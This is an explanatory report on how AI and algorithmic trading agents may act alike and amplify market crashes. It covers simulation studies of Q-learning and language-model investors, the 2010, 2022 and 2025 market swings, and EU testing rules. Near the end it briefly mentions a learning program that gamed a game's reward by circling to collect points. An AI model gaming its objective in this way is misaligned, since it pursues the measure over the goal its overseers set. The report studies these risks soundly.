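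The Q-learning and language-model investors both redeemed when the fund was weak and stayed when it was strong. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.56, as if each expected the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay. Some language-model investors in this range expected the others to stay, and stayed too. The rest redeemed because they expected a rush, had no idea what the others would do, or planned for the worst.

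This disagreement is less reassuring than disagreement among people. All 30 investors were the same model with the same instructions, and Anand and colleagues attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between requests, which led the model to follow different lines of reasoning. A small hint about what other investors were doing might have led all of them to make the same choice.

The researchers then added the risk of default. A lower θ now made the fund more likely to pay nothing, rather than reducing the payoff. The average payoff stayed the same, and the language-model investors, which worked out averages, hardly changed their behaviour. The Q-learning investors redeemed far more. They switched from full redemption to staying only at a θ of about 0.85, well above the point at which staying is better whatever the others do.

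### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues attribute the excessive redemptions to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. The following example uses their settings.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and all the investors stay. The fund pays 2 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise, so staying is worth 1.60 on average, against a certain 1 from redeeming. After each round, the program moves its estimate of an action's value a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. A run of defaults then has this effect:

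| Defaults in a row | Estimated value of staying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.94 |

After the fifth default, redeeming looks better, so the program redeems, earns 1 every time and learns nothing more about staying. It can correct this mistake only when it tries an action at random, which it does in fewer than 1% of rounds by the end of training. Any five rounds have only a 1 in 3,125 chance of all ending in default, but such runs will happen over hundreds of thousands of rounds.

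Other investors' redemptions make the mistake harder to correct. If the program tries staying again and the fund does well, but the 29 others have redeemed, staying pays only 1.31. This raises the estimate to 0.98, still below 1. In the collusion experiments, a similar flaw made the programs trade cautiously and raised their joint profits, but here it leaves every investor worse off.

Three further tests support this explanation. When investors still received 0.75 after a default and the average payoff was unchanged, the point at which they stopped redeeming fell by about 20 percentage points. When the fund could also run out of cash, investors kept redeeming up to a θ of about 0.95. Programs that gave less weight to the latest payoff took longer to start redeeming, and the slowest learners had hardly begun when training ended.

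Continuing to experiment would make the estimates more accurate, but Anand and colleagues consider this unrealistic because training is costly. That objection seems weaker for a firm that trains its programs in a simulator, where a bad choice wastes only computing time. The result is therefore a warning about one basic algorithm under a particular training schedule, and a careful developer could avoid some of the problem.

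### When investors receive different information

Anand and colleagues also gave each investor a slightly different estimate of θ. With estimates off by up to 0.05, the language-model investors all reasoned that everybody would redeem below some cut-off, and their choices closely matched the theory. When the true θ was 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed, only because their estimates differed.

Some of the language models labelled the problem a "global game", the textbook name for this kind of situation. The prompt had specified the exact distribution of the other investors' errors, which real investors never know. It is therefore unclear whether different information would steady the models as well outside the laboratory.

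Q-learning investors redeemed more than the theory predicts when their estimates were imprecise. But without default risk, they no longer all redeemed together, because differences in information led some to stay permanently while others left.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. One version removed every mention of funds and money and offered a choice between "Action A" and "Action B" with the same payoffs. With this version, more of the language-model investors expected the others to stay, and fewer chose the action equivalent to redeeming. Anand and colleagues suggest that financial language may make the model more cautious, though they did not test this directly.

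### Language models in place of finance professionals

The Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), allows a direct comparison between AI and human traders because it repeated a 2009 experiment in which Cipriani and Guarino tested 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Eight traders take turns in random order, and each sees the earlier trades but not the other traders' hints. An automated market maker adjusts the price after every trade.

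Before learning the hint, each trader says what he would do after a good hint and after a bad one, which shows directly whether he is herding. If most of the others have bought and he would buy in both cases, he is following the crowd and ignoring his own information. Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

The experiment had two main versions. In the first, everyone knew there was news about the asset, so the price responded fully to each trade. It started at 50, and one purchase raised it to 70. If the second trader then got a bad hint, it cancelled out the information from the first purchase and the asset was worth 50 to him, so his best choice was to sell. A trader in this version always did best by following his hint.

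In the second version, the market maker thinks there is probably no news and moves the price only slightly. After several purchases, the price can still be so low that even a trader with a bad hint would profit from herding.

| Decision | People, full price response | AI, full price response | People, weak price response | AI, weak price response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows either hint | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
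| Follows one hint, does not trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Makes the same trade after either hint | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Does not trade after either hint | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

The language models relied on their private information more than the professionals did, and none herded in either version. In the first version, 9.4% of the models made the same trade whichever hint they received, and all of these traded against the crowd.

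They did so because they ignored what earlier trades had revealed. In one case, the price was 15.52 after a series of sales. An agent with a bad hint reasoned that the asset still had a 30% chance of being worth 100, so it should buy because the asset was worth 30. However, the low price already reflected the bad hints behind the earlier sales. If the agent had combined that price with its own bad hint, it would have valued the asset at about 7. About 63% of the models' explanations contained this shortcut.

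A buyer who makes this mistake helps the market at their own expense by supporting a falling price. A firm would have a strong reason to correct the mistake, and correcting it would remove the stabilising effect.

### Can a prompt make them herd?

Hansen and Lee tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt whenever herding was the most profitable choice. In the version with a weak price response, the models herded in 47% of decisions, up from none. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 lire, the experiment's invented currency. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions, Claude 3.7 in 40% and Nova Pro in none.

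Hansen and Lee describe the added sentence as guiding the models to maximise profit, but it told them to follow the herd. Simply asking a model to act as a professional trader who maximises the firm's profits made little difference. It also did not matter whether the researchers made a lira worthless or worth a million pounds. A real firm could not write the added sentence, because it would not know when the crowd was right. It might get a similar result by training a model on past profits, but the researchers did not test this.

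Another variation changed the colours of the hints, which were originally white for good news and blue for bad. Using green for good news and red for bad had little effect. But when red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad. The newer Claude 3.7 gave much the same answers under every colour scheme. If many firms used a model with a flaw like Claude 3.5's, their agents could all sell at the same moment without copying one another. Hansen and Lee's measure would count these decisions as errors rather than herding.

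The same problem limits the study's most reassuring result, that language models copy a crowd less than professionals do. Each trader received a separate hint, so traders who relied on their hints often disagreed. Real agents may read the same news with the same model, and relying on their own information would then lead them to the same trade. Hansen and Lee say they did not study the risk from firms using similar models. Their results are good evidence that the models copy less, but do not show whether the models' own judgements would coincide.

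### Following trends and following orders

In the Federal Reserve experiment, the price depended on one trader at a time. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, instead had six agents forecast a price at the same time, with their average forecast determining what the price would be:

price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + a small random amount

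The asset's true value is 60. If all six agents forecast 70, the price is about 69.5, so their forecasts seem almost right and they have little reason to change them. Investors in a share market can also bring about the higher price they expect by buying. The study compared this with a market where higher forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect a high price plant too much. In that market, forecasts of 70 produce a price of about 50.5, which makes the mistake obvious.

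Each market ran for 50 rounds, and the researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment on people. In the share-like market, people expected about two thirds of the latest price change to continue. GPT-4 did much the same, while the older GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly and produced long bubbles. In the other market, neither the models nor the people clearly followed trends. The six AI agents also behaved more alike than six people did.

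When GPT-4 agents traded in the share-like market, the price usually settled a little above 60, but only if the agents could reread their reasoning from at least the last three rounds. When they could reread only the last round, the price did not settle. The length of the agents' memory therefore determined whether this market was stable, though a developer could easily treat it as a minor technical setting.

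One of the GPT-3.5 bubbles ended largely by accident, not because any agent had worked out that the price was too high. One agent wrote that it expected the price to rise further, but gave a forecast €2.50 lower than its last one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the high randomness setting. The lower forecast stopped the rise, and the other agents gradually turned pessimistic.

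In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a more realistic stock market, with dividends and an order book. Written instructions gave the agents roles such as value investor, momentum trader (who follows price trends) or market maker. In one example, an agent divided an expected yearly dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5% to value the share at $28. The price was $29, so the agent offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

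Lopez-Lira's agents followed their instructions even when they lost money. Depending on the mix of roles, the market could move towards the true value, form a bubble or react too slowly to news. Hansen and Lee found that telling a model it was a professional trader made little difference, but they mostly described who the agent was, while Lopez-Lira told it how to trade. An instruction to sell after a 5% loss would therefore probably have a strong effect.

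Lopez-Lira also warns that agents built on similar models might respond alike and amplify a price move. This is a reasonable inference from how closely the agents follow their prompts, but the paper does not estimate the size of the effect.

### Newer models and mixed markets

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven newer models on financial problems where individual caution can ruin the group. All participants in a run used the same model. In the first problem, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw from a bank that would survive if they stayed. In the second, eight lenders decide whether to demand repayment from a borrower or extend their loans.

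The bank failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%) and the borrower in 29 of 35 (83%). No model was safe in both settings. With DeepSeek depositors, the bank survived all five runs, but with DeepSeek lenders, the borrower failed in all five. With Claude Sonnet, the bank failed in every run and the borrower survived three of five. A firm or regulator that tested a model on only one of these problems could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

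The failure rates are weak evidence about real banks, because Fu and colleagues deliberately set the conditions close to a tipping point. The simulator may also have made bank runs more likely, because it asked each depositor for a probability of withdrawing and then drew the decision at random. A depositor that gives a 5% probability in every round strongly favours staying, but has a 46% chance of leaving at some point in 12 rounds. However, the bank failed in 17 of 20 simulations even when the researchers made conditions more favourable.

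Bank failures fell from 77% to 26% when depositors could form a coalition and promise to stay, with advance notice before leaving. In share markets, the closest equivalent may be designated market makers' agreements with exchanges, but these don't stop other investors from selling.

AI traders that act alike can also make prices more accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), identical language-model agents traded alongside a market maker and traders who bought and sold at random. As language models replaced the random traders, the price stayed closer to the share's true value. This held for all three models tested, and the model that traded most aggressively on pricing errors did best. The paper concluded from this experiment that correlated behaviour need not destabilise a market.

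The agents helped because they all traded towards the true value. In a thin market, the same strategy could push the price further from that value, as an invented example shows. Suppose a share trades €1 below its value, and the agents' combined purchases raise the price by 50 cents. Half the error remains, and the next round of trading halves it again. In a thinner market, where the same purchases move the price five times as far, they raise it by €2.50, leaving it €1.50 too high. If the agents then sell in proportion to the new error, the price falls by €3.75 and ends up €2.25 too low. The agents' estimate of the value is still right, but each round of trading moves the price by more than the error it is correcting.

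*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated agents that react to a headline by selling. Their decisions followed response patterns that the researchers had measured in language models. When 200 agents each placed a single sell order, the market crashed in 87% to 93% of runs. With a mix of three different models, it still crashed in 92% of runs. A market with several AI providers is no safer if all their models respond to the headline the same way. In Kohli's simulation of investment agents, adding providers likewise had no clear benefit in normal conditions.

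Changing the timing worked better. When 200 agents each split their sale into two orders, the crash rate fell to between 13% and 17%, and with four orders it fell to zero. When agents traded on separate timetables, at intervals of one to ten minutes, even 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs. But both remedies failed with more agents. The market crashed in 97% of runs with 600 agents on separate timetables, and in every run with 400 agents splitting their orders. These agent numbers depend on how much each simulated agent sells and how deep the market is, so they cannot be applied to a real exchange.

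Even in a market with several models, most orders at a given moment may come from one of them. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) examines this with five agents each from Llama, Qwen and Mistral, any of which can choose not to trade. If a news item prompts only the Llama agents to trade, every order in that round comes from a single model. A regulator that only counted which models firms had installed would not see this concentration.

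*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that model families traded substantially differently in auctions where buyers and sellers both post prices. The AI markets were also worse than human ones at reaching the competitive price. Differences between models make simultaneous selling less likely only if the models also respond differently to the event that triggers it.

### Comparing architectures and prompts

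The ECB experiment is the only one of these that compares learning programs and language models on the same problem. The learning programs were vulnerable to rare losses because they based their decisions on payoffs they had experienced. The language models worked from the description they received, so their behaviour depended more on wording, memory and explicit instructions.

| Agents | What made them act alike | What reduced it |
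|---|---|---|
| Q-learning investors | Occasional total losses during training | Smaller losses, slower learning or different information |
| Language models in the Federal Reserve test | A sentence saying that herding was optimal | Separate private hints |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forecasters | Forecasts that made themselves come true | More randomness in the answers |
| Agents reacting to a headline | The same news at the same time | Split orders and separate timetables |

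The third row has the weakest evidence because it is based on a single bubble that ended with a random forecast. Randomness also has a drawback, since it deepened the falls in Kohli's simulation.

Anand and colleagues did not study markets that mix learning programs with language models, and they leave this to future research. Such a mix could be more stable than either group alone if the language models stayed in a sound fund while the learning programs withdrew. It could also be less stable if the language models took those withdrawals as a sign that everyone was about to leave.

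### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is preparing a test with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will place language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules.

The partners want to know how the models interpret information, divide up their money and respond to limits over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. In its outline of the project, BIS also aims to examine whether the models amplify market stress and to try ways of changing their behaviour. It plans to deliver a working simulation and a report.

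BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results. The comparison with fixed rules should be useful, because an automatic rule to sell when volatility rises can make managers sell at the same time even without AI. But the project studies how managers divide up a portfolio, a slower decision than how to trade in an order book.

### What the simulations leave out

None of these tests runs at the speed of a live exchange. Lopez-Lira used separate trading rounds because language models are too slow for continuous trading, and shuffled the agents' orders within each round so that no agent gained by submitting early. In a real market, a fast program could cancel its bids before a slower agent's sell order arrived. The agent would then sell into a thinner order book than the one it had seen.

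The markets are simplified too. The ECB experiment has no share price, and a single formula sets the price in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' study. Lopez-Lira's market has an order book, but simulated agents place the orders. None of the tests places AI agents among the market makers, pension funds and arbitrageurs that trade on a European exchange, so none can show whether those participants would absorb simultaneous selling by the AI agents or add to it.

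Some results also rest on few repetitions. Fu and colleagues ran each model five times per setting, and Anand and colleagues repeated the language-model test three times. Those are enough runs to reveal a large difference between zero and five bank failures, but too few to estimate how often a rare crash would happen.

The largest gap is that none of these experiments tests the supervised forecasting models that trading firms already use. These models were common among the high-frequency traders in the AFM's 2022 study. Firms keep their trained models secret, so a researcher who built a substitute would have to guess at the inputs, training data and risk limits. Those features are the most likely to determine whether two firms sell at the same time.

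## Examining past crashes for the part algorithms played

Real crashes involve the traders and models that simulations leave out, but nobody can test the algorithms' effect by rerunning a crash without them. Investigators therefore divide a crash into a trigger, an amplification and a recovery, and look for records of each stage.

| Part of the crash | What investigators must establish | Records they need |
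|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Who sold first, how much and why | Trades by account, and the seller's internal logs |
| Amplification | Who sold or cancelled bids because the price was falling | Every order and cancellation, with exact times and the algorithm behind it |
| Recovery | Who bought, and whether the first seller stopped | Trades by account, new orders and trading halts |

Amplification is the hardest to measure because investigators must estimate how far the market would have fallen without other traders' reactions. Suppose an index drops 4%, and investigators estimate that the first seller's orders alone would have lowered it by 2.5%. Other traders' reactions then account for 1.5 percentage points, so g in the earlier feedback formula is about 0.38. If the first seller's actual impact was 3.5%, the reactions account for only half a point and g is about 0.13. An error of that size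 is quite possible when the order is far larger than any the market has seen before.

A program that sells during a crash may not be reacting to it. An execution algorithm that sells 1,000 shares a minute all day will keep selling while prices fall. To know whether the fall made a program sell more, investigators need its rules or the program itself.

### The Nordic flash crash of 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order-entry screen had separate fields for the value of a basket of shares and the number of units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 shares in 13 countries.

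The trader then checked a field that normally displays the basket's value. Because a data feed was down, the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but the trader overrode all the others without scrolling down. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final message that gave the remaining total of about $196 billion.

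| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248bn |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected part | 7 | $7bn |
| The rest went to an execution algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Controls suspended orders that had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |
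| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The execution algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. It split each order into pieces to sell over the rest of the day, in line with normal trading volume, and so never displayed the full size to the market. But the orders were so large that it sold $1.4 billion in just under 14 minutes, or about $100 million a minute. The intended basket, spread evenly until the close, would have been sold at a rate of about $130,000 a minute.

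Several missing or badly set controls let this happen. A hard limit on the total value of a basket had applied at Citigroup's New York desk since 2013, but not at its London desk. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident. Citigroup also already blocked orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume if they were sent by another route. That rule would have prevented the incident too, by cancelling every order that got past the hard blocks. Each of those orders was therefore for roughly a full day's normal trading or more.

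Another control suspended an order once the share's price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% at the start of the pandemic and had not reviewed it since. The control still suspended eight orders, which means some shares had moved at least 15%, about twice as far as the worst-hit national index.

Citigroup's monitoring also failed. A team covering for absent colleagues did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While prices fell, the team rang other desks and read newswires to find out why, without realising that the orders were Citigroup's own. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing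 its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. The trader eventually noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen at 09:07 and cancelled the orders at 09:10.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The Nordic markets fell furthest. Denmark fell by about 6.5%, Finland by 7% and Sweden by 8%, according to a Nasdaq announcement in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Mellor (2022) reported in *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash in European shares* that the main Dutch index fell by around 3% and the Belgian one by over 5%.

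Nordic prices were back near their earlier levels after about seven minutes. By 1 p.m. the Stockholm index was down 1.1% on the day, roughly in line with other markets, according to Treasury & Risk's *Five-Minute Flash Crash Hits Nordic Equity Markets* (2022).

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and then paid fines in several countries:

| Authority | Fine |
|---|---|
| PRA (UK) | £33.9 million |
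| FCA (UK) | £27.8 million |
| BaFin (Germany) | €12.975 million |
| Nasdaq Stockholm | SEK 6 million |
| Swiss stock exchange regulator | CHF 500,000 |
| Nasdaq Helsinki | €350,000 |

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined a separate Citigroup company (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). That company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London, but BaFin still held it responsible.

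### What other firms' algorithms did that morning

Citigroup settled with both UK regulators, so its own mistakes are well documented. It is much less clear how far other firms' algorithms deepened the fall. The FCA's notice deals with Citigroup's orders and controls and does not analyse other firms' trading.

Some people in the market did blame other algorithms. John Plassard, a director at the Swiss bank Mirabaud, told Bloomberg that the real problem was "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered". A stop is an order to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Others pointed to trend-following funds, according to HedgeNordic's *Did CTAs Exacerbate the Flash Crash?* (2022). Both explanations are plausible because a fall of several percent in five minutes would trigger many automatic sales, but neither came with order data.

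The Swiss figures allow a rough check. Citigroup sold about CHF 108 million of shares in Switzerland, where the main index fell by a little over 1.6%, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss regulator fines US bank Citi over fat-finger crash*. The Swedish index fell about five times as far. Under the square-root rule for price impact, a fall five times as large takes 25 times as much selling in an equally deep market. That would be CHF 2.7 billion, about twice what Citigroup sold in all of Europe. Either the Swedish order books were much thinner, other traders joined in the selling, or both. Sweden's share market is smaller than Switzerland's, so thinner books must explain some of the gap, but only the exchange's order records could show how much.

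If Nordic prices began to fall when Citigroup started selling, just before 08:57 London time, they had largely recovered by about 09:04. The last orders were still active six minutes later, so buyers were probably absorbing Citigroup's sales before the trader noticed the mistake. Citigroup's controls also helped by suspending most of the orders, often because the algorithm was sending messages too fast. It is not public who the buyers were, or whether market makers' programs were among them.

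Even the exchange, Nasdaq, did not find the trigger until more than an hour after the trader had entered the order. Its own data showed that Citigroup was the largest seller, but not why it was selling. The person registered as Citigroup's head of trading had left that role, and Nasdaq had to make several phone calls to find somebody who could explain. If the cause had been a program's learned behaviour instead of a number in the wrong field, perhaps nobody at the firm could have explained it so soon.

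### The US crash of 6 May 2010

Evidence of how algorithms interacted is much better for the American flash crash of 6 May 2010, because regulators and researchers could follow many firms' trading at once. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day at its lowest, and prices recovered much of the sudden fall within about 20 minutes.

The US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that autumn. The report covered the sources of the selling, the effect on the main participants and their withdrawal from the market, other possible factors, and the order books of selected shares and exchange-traded funds, according to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* (2010).

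The regulators found that a large investor had started an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm's target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, then began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

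A hypothetical example shows why that combination was dangerous. If 20,000 contracts traded in the last minute, the algorithm's target for the next minute is to sell 1,800. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth and volume rises to 60,000, the target rises to 5,400, although no additional investor wants to buy. The algorithm treats heavy volume as a sign that the market can absorb more selling. The high-frequency programs also made sense for their owners, since each was getting rid of contracts its owner did not want to hold.

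The fall spread from the futures to shares and exchange-traded funds, where many firms paused their trading systems or withdrew their orders. Some trades went through at prices as low as a cent a share because hardly any genuine bids were left. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading was enough for buyers to return. The large seller's algorithm kept selling for several more minutes while prices rose, so its selling alone cannot account for the fall.

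That is one reason the trigger remains disputed. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the large investor's sales made up only a small part of trading. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in west London, with spoofing the same futures contract on that day and many others. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The regulators' report had not mentioned him, and economists have since disagreed about whether his false sell orders were large enough to contribute to the crash.

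Researchers who could identify individual accounts in the futures market tested how traders responded to the selling, and summarised their work on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog. They sorted accounts into groups, such as high-frequency traders and market makers, by how each account traded. No firm in this market had a formal duty to keep quoting prices. The most active high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. They had never been willing to hold many contracts for long, and the selling that afternoon exceeded what all such firms together would take on.

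An investigator who looked for amplification only in programs that behaved unusually during the crash would have missed these traders, even though their ordinary behaviour raised the volume that the selling algorithm was following. Algorithms can also interact badly without learning anything, as the selling algorithm did by following a simple, fixed rule.

### The false report of a tariff pause in April 2025

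The AFM's example of algorithmic feedback is the swing in American shares on 7 April 2025, which is recent enough for modern AI to have played a part. The AFM traces the swing to a false post about a tariff pause from an X account with just over 1,100 followers. It believes trading models took in the post and amplified it.

The published timeline does not fit this neatly. The value of American shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m. New York time, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025). But the earliest post PolitiFact identified dates from 10:11. An account with 850,000 followers repeated the claim two minutes later. According to an Axios timeline, CNBC mentioned it on air at about 10:14 while trying to explain why the market was moving. Reuters then cited CNBC.

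If the rise began at 10:08, something other than the post started it. The rumour may already have been passing between traders in private, or somebody may have posted it earlier and deleted it. Shares had also fallen so steeply over the previous days that it would not have taken much to set off a rebound. The post may then have amplified the rise.

The published accounts also don't show that machines did most of the buying. Ten minutes is long enough for people to read a headline, see it repeated on television and place an order. The first post predicted the "mother of all squeezes". A squeeze is a feedback loop that existed long before computers. Traders who have bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares rush to buy them back as the price rises, which pushes the price up further.

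The size of the swing depends on where the measurement starts. The S&P 500 rose by 8.5% from its low to its high, calculated from the AFM's figures, while Fortune (2025) described a rise of over 7%. Neither figure separates the effect of the false report from any recovery already under way.

Order records could settle much of this. A program that reads posts directly can place an order within a fraction of a second, while a person needs at least a few seconds. A burst of buying immediately after 10:11, from accounts whose firms subscribe to automated feeds of social media posts, would be good evidence for the AFM's explanation. A gradual increase after the CNBC broadcast would point to human traders. The example shows that false information can move a whole market within minutes, but the AFM published no such order data, so its claim about trading models is only an inference.

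The AFM gives no figures for European shares either. European exchanges were open at the time (10:11 in New York was 16:11 in Amsterdam), and arbitrage programs would be expected to pass on such a large move in American futures. The STOXX Europe 600 index closed about 4.5% lower that day, but a closing price cannot show what happened during those ten minutes. The case is therefore American evidence about a risk that could reach Europe, and it does not establish how much of the swing spread there.

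### Smaller crashes in Europe

Smaller crashes are common enough for researchers to compare many of them instead of relying on one unusual day. Bellia and colleagues' study of French shares is the most useful European example, because its data label each order by the type of firm and by whether the firm was trading for itself, for a client or as a market maker. But the labels don't show whether a market maker's program follows handwritten rules or uses a trained model.

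In *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied crashes lasting 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq shares between 2008 and 2010. Hardly any human could have reacted in that time, so algorithms must have done nearly all the trading. The researchers still found the behaviour of high-frequency traders ambiguous.

Flash crashes in government bonds suggest that amplification can begin before the price moves. In *Flash crashes on sovereign bond markets*, Bouveret, Haferkorn and colleagues (2022) examined one crash in German bonds and one in Italian bonds, and found that liquidity had vanished before each. An investigator who looked only at data from when prices began to fall would miss this, and might blame the first large seller for a price impact that a deeper market would have absorbed. Bonds trade differently from shares, so the finding doesn't show that liquidity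 also vanishes before share crashes, but it is a reason to check the order books from before those crashes.

Another Citigroup mistake, described in the same PRA notice, shows that prices alone can mislead. In May 2018 a client asked the firm to buy and sell 3.5 million shares of one company at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The two orders should have cancelled out, but the exchange rejected both for being too large. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase in time. They split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction, with no price limit and no matching sale. The closing price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

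A researcher with only price data would see a sudden rise and reversal, which either manipulation or trend-following algorithms could equally well have caused. The firm's internal records point to a more mundane cause. A study that counts hundreds of small crashes has no such records for most of them, so it can show which kinds of trader were active but seldom why a particular crash began.

### Whether learning systems have caused a European crash

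No published investigation appears to have traced a European share crash to self-learning trading programs. The May 2022 crash began with a human mistake, which a conventional execution algorithm carried out. The AFM's April 2026 warning about self-learning trading drew on academic research and on a computer game in which a program had learned to drive a boat in circles to collect points. Its example of a feedback loop was the American market swing of 2025. The AFM would probably have cited a clear European case if it had known of one.

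Yet this lack of findings is only weak evidence that learning systems are harmless. If they had contributed to ten crashes, and investigators had a 5% chance of discovering this each time, there would be a 60% chance of missing all ten. With a 50% chance of discovery each time, the probability of missing all ten would be about one in a thousand. The lack of findings is therefore reassuring only if investigators could have recognised a learning system.

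Investigators would currently find it hard to establish what part algorithms played in a crash. Neither transaction reports nor researchers' data sets show which algorithms use machine learning. The AFM adds that a self-learning program's behaviour can change as its data change, even if its code stays the same. The program an investigator examines months later may therefore no longer act as it did on the day of the crash. Programs are even harder to trace if they draw on many data feeds, vary their timing at random or spread their orders over several venues.

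Learned models have almost certainly been present in European crashes, however. They were already standard at the four Dutch firms in the AFM's 2022 study, so they must have been trading on 2 May of that year. Their presence does not show that their forecasts made any difference. If a trader following a rule of thumb would have cancelled the same bids at the same moment as a trained model, the learning did not contribute to the fall.

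To find out whether a program's learned forecasts changed its orders during a crash, an investigator would have to run it twice on that day's data, once as it was and once with a simple fixed rule in place of the forecasts, and compare the orders. The AFM wants firms to document their model versions, retraining, changes of objective and human interventions, which would make this test much easier. Replaying one firm's program would still not reproduce the crash, because different orders would have led other firms' programs to respond differently. To reproduce it, a regulator would need to run the programs of several competing firms, as they stood on the day, together in one simulated order book.

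## Safeguards at trading firms and exchanges

EU law makes each firm responsible for its own programs and each venue responsible for its own market, but it does not require anyone to run competing firms' programs together before they go live. Article 17 of MiFID II sets out the duties of firms that trade algorithmically, and Article 48 sets out those of trading venues. The European Commission supplies the details in two technical standards. RTS 6, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), applies to firms, and RTS 7, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), applies to exchanges and rival platforms.

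The numerical requirements mostly concern speed and capacity:

| Safeguard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Alerts during trading, at firms and venues | Within five seconds of the event |
| A firm's yearly stress test | Twice its highest number of messages and twice its highest trading volume in the past six months |
| A venue's capacity | Twice its highest number of messages per second in the past five years |
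| Largest order | No set figure; firms and venues choose their own limits |
| Price fall that stops trading | No set figure; each venue chooses its own level |

### Testing before a program goes live

A firm must test a trading program before first using it and again after any substantial update. It runs the tests away from its live systems, in its own test environment or one that a venue or supplier provides. The firm must show that the program does nothing unintended, keeps working when markets are under stress and does not contribute to disorderly trading. A separate conformance test checks more basic matters, such as whether the program handles the exchange's messages correctly. Someone senior management has designated must then approve the launch. The firm also sets launch limits on the number of different shares and venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions.

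Only the check for disorderly trading comes close to addressing how trading programs interact, and RTS 6 does not specify how firms should simulate other traders in that check. A firm could, for instance, replay last year's order book data, but neither the recorded prices nor competitors' programs would react to its program's sales.

Exchanges do little to check how different firms' programs interact. Members must certify that they have tested their programs to avoid causing disorderly trading and explain how, but RTS 7 does not oblige the exchange to check the method or the result. The exchange must offer a test environment, which can be a realistic simulation or a set of dummy securities, but members may do this testing elsewhere. Every member can therefore certify its programs without anyone having tested two firms' programs together.

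The testing rules in RTS 6 exempt programs, including AI systems, that decide what to buy or sell but leave people to carry out the trades by non-automated means. An AI agent that advised a hundred fund managers to sell the same share would not need this kind of test if the managers placed their orders by telephone.

### When retraining calls for a new test

The testing duties depend on what counts as an algorithm and as a change to one. Firms have interpreted both differently, so ESMA defined them in its supervisory briefing of February 2026. An algorithm is a computerised set of instructions or rules that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order. A strategy is the decision logic, in one or more algorithms, that pursues a defined objective such as arbitrage. ESMA noted that without a common definition, one firm may treat trading in many shares and venues as a single strategy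 while another claims to have thousands.

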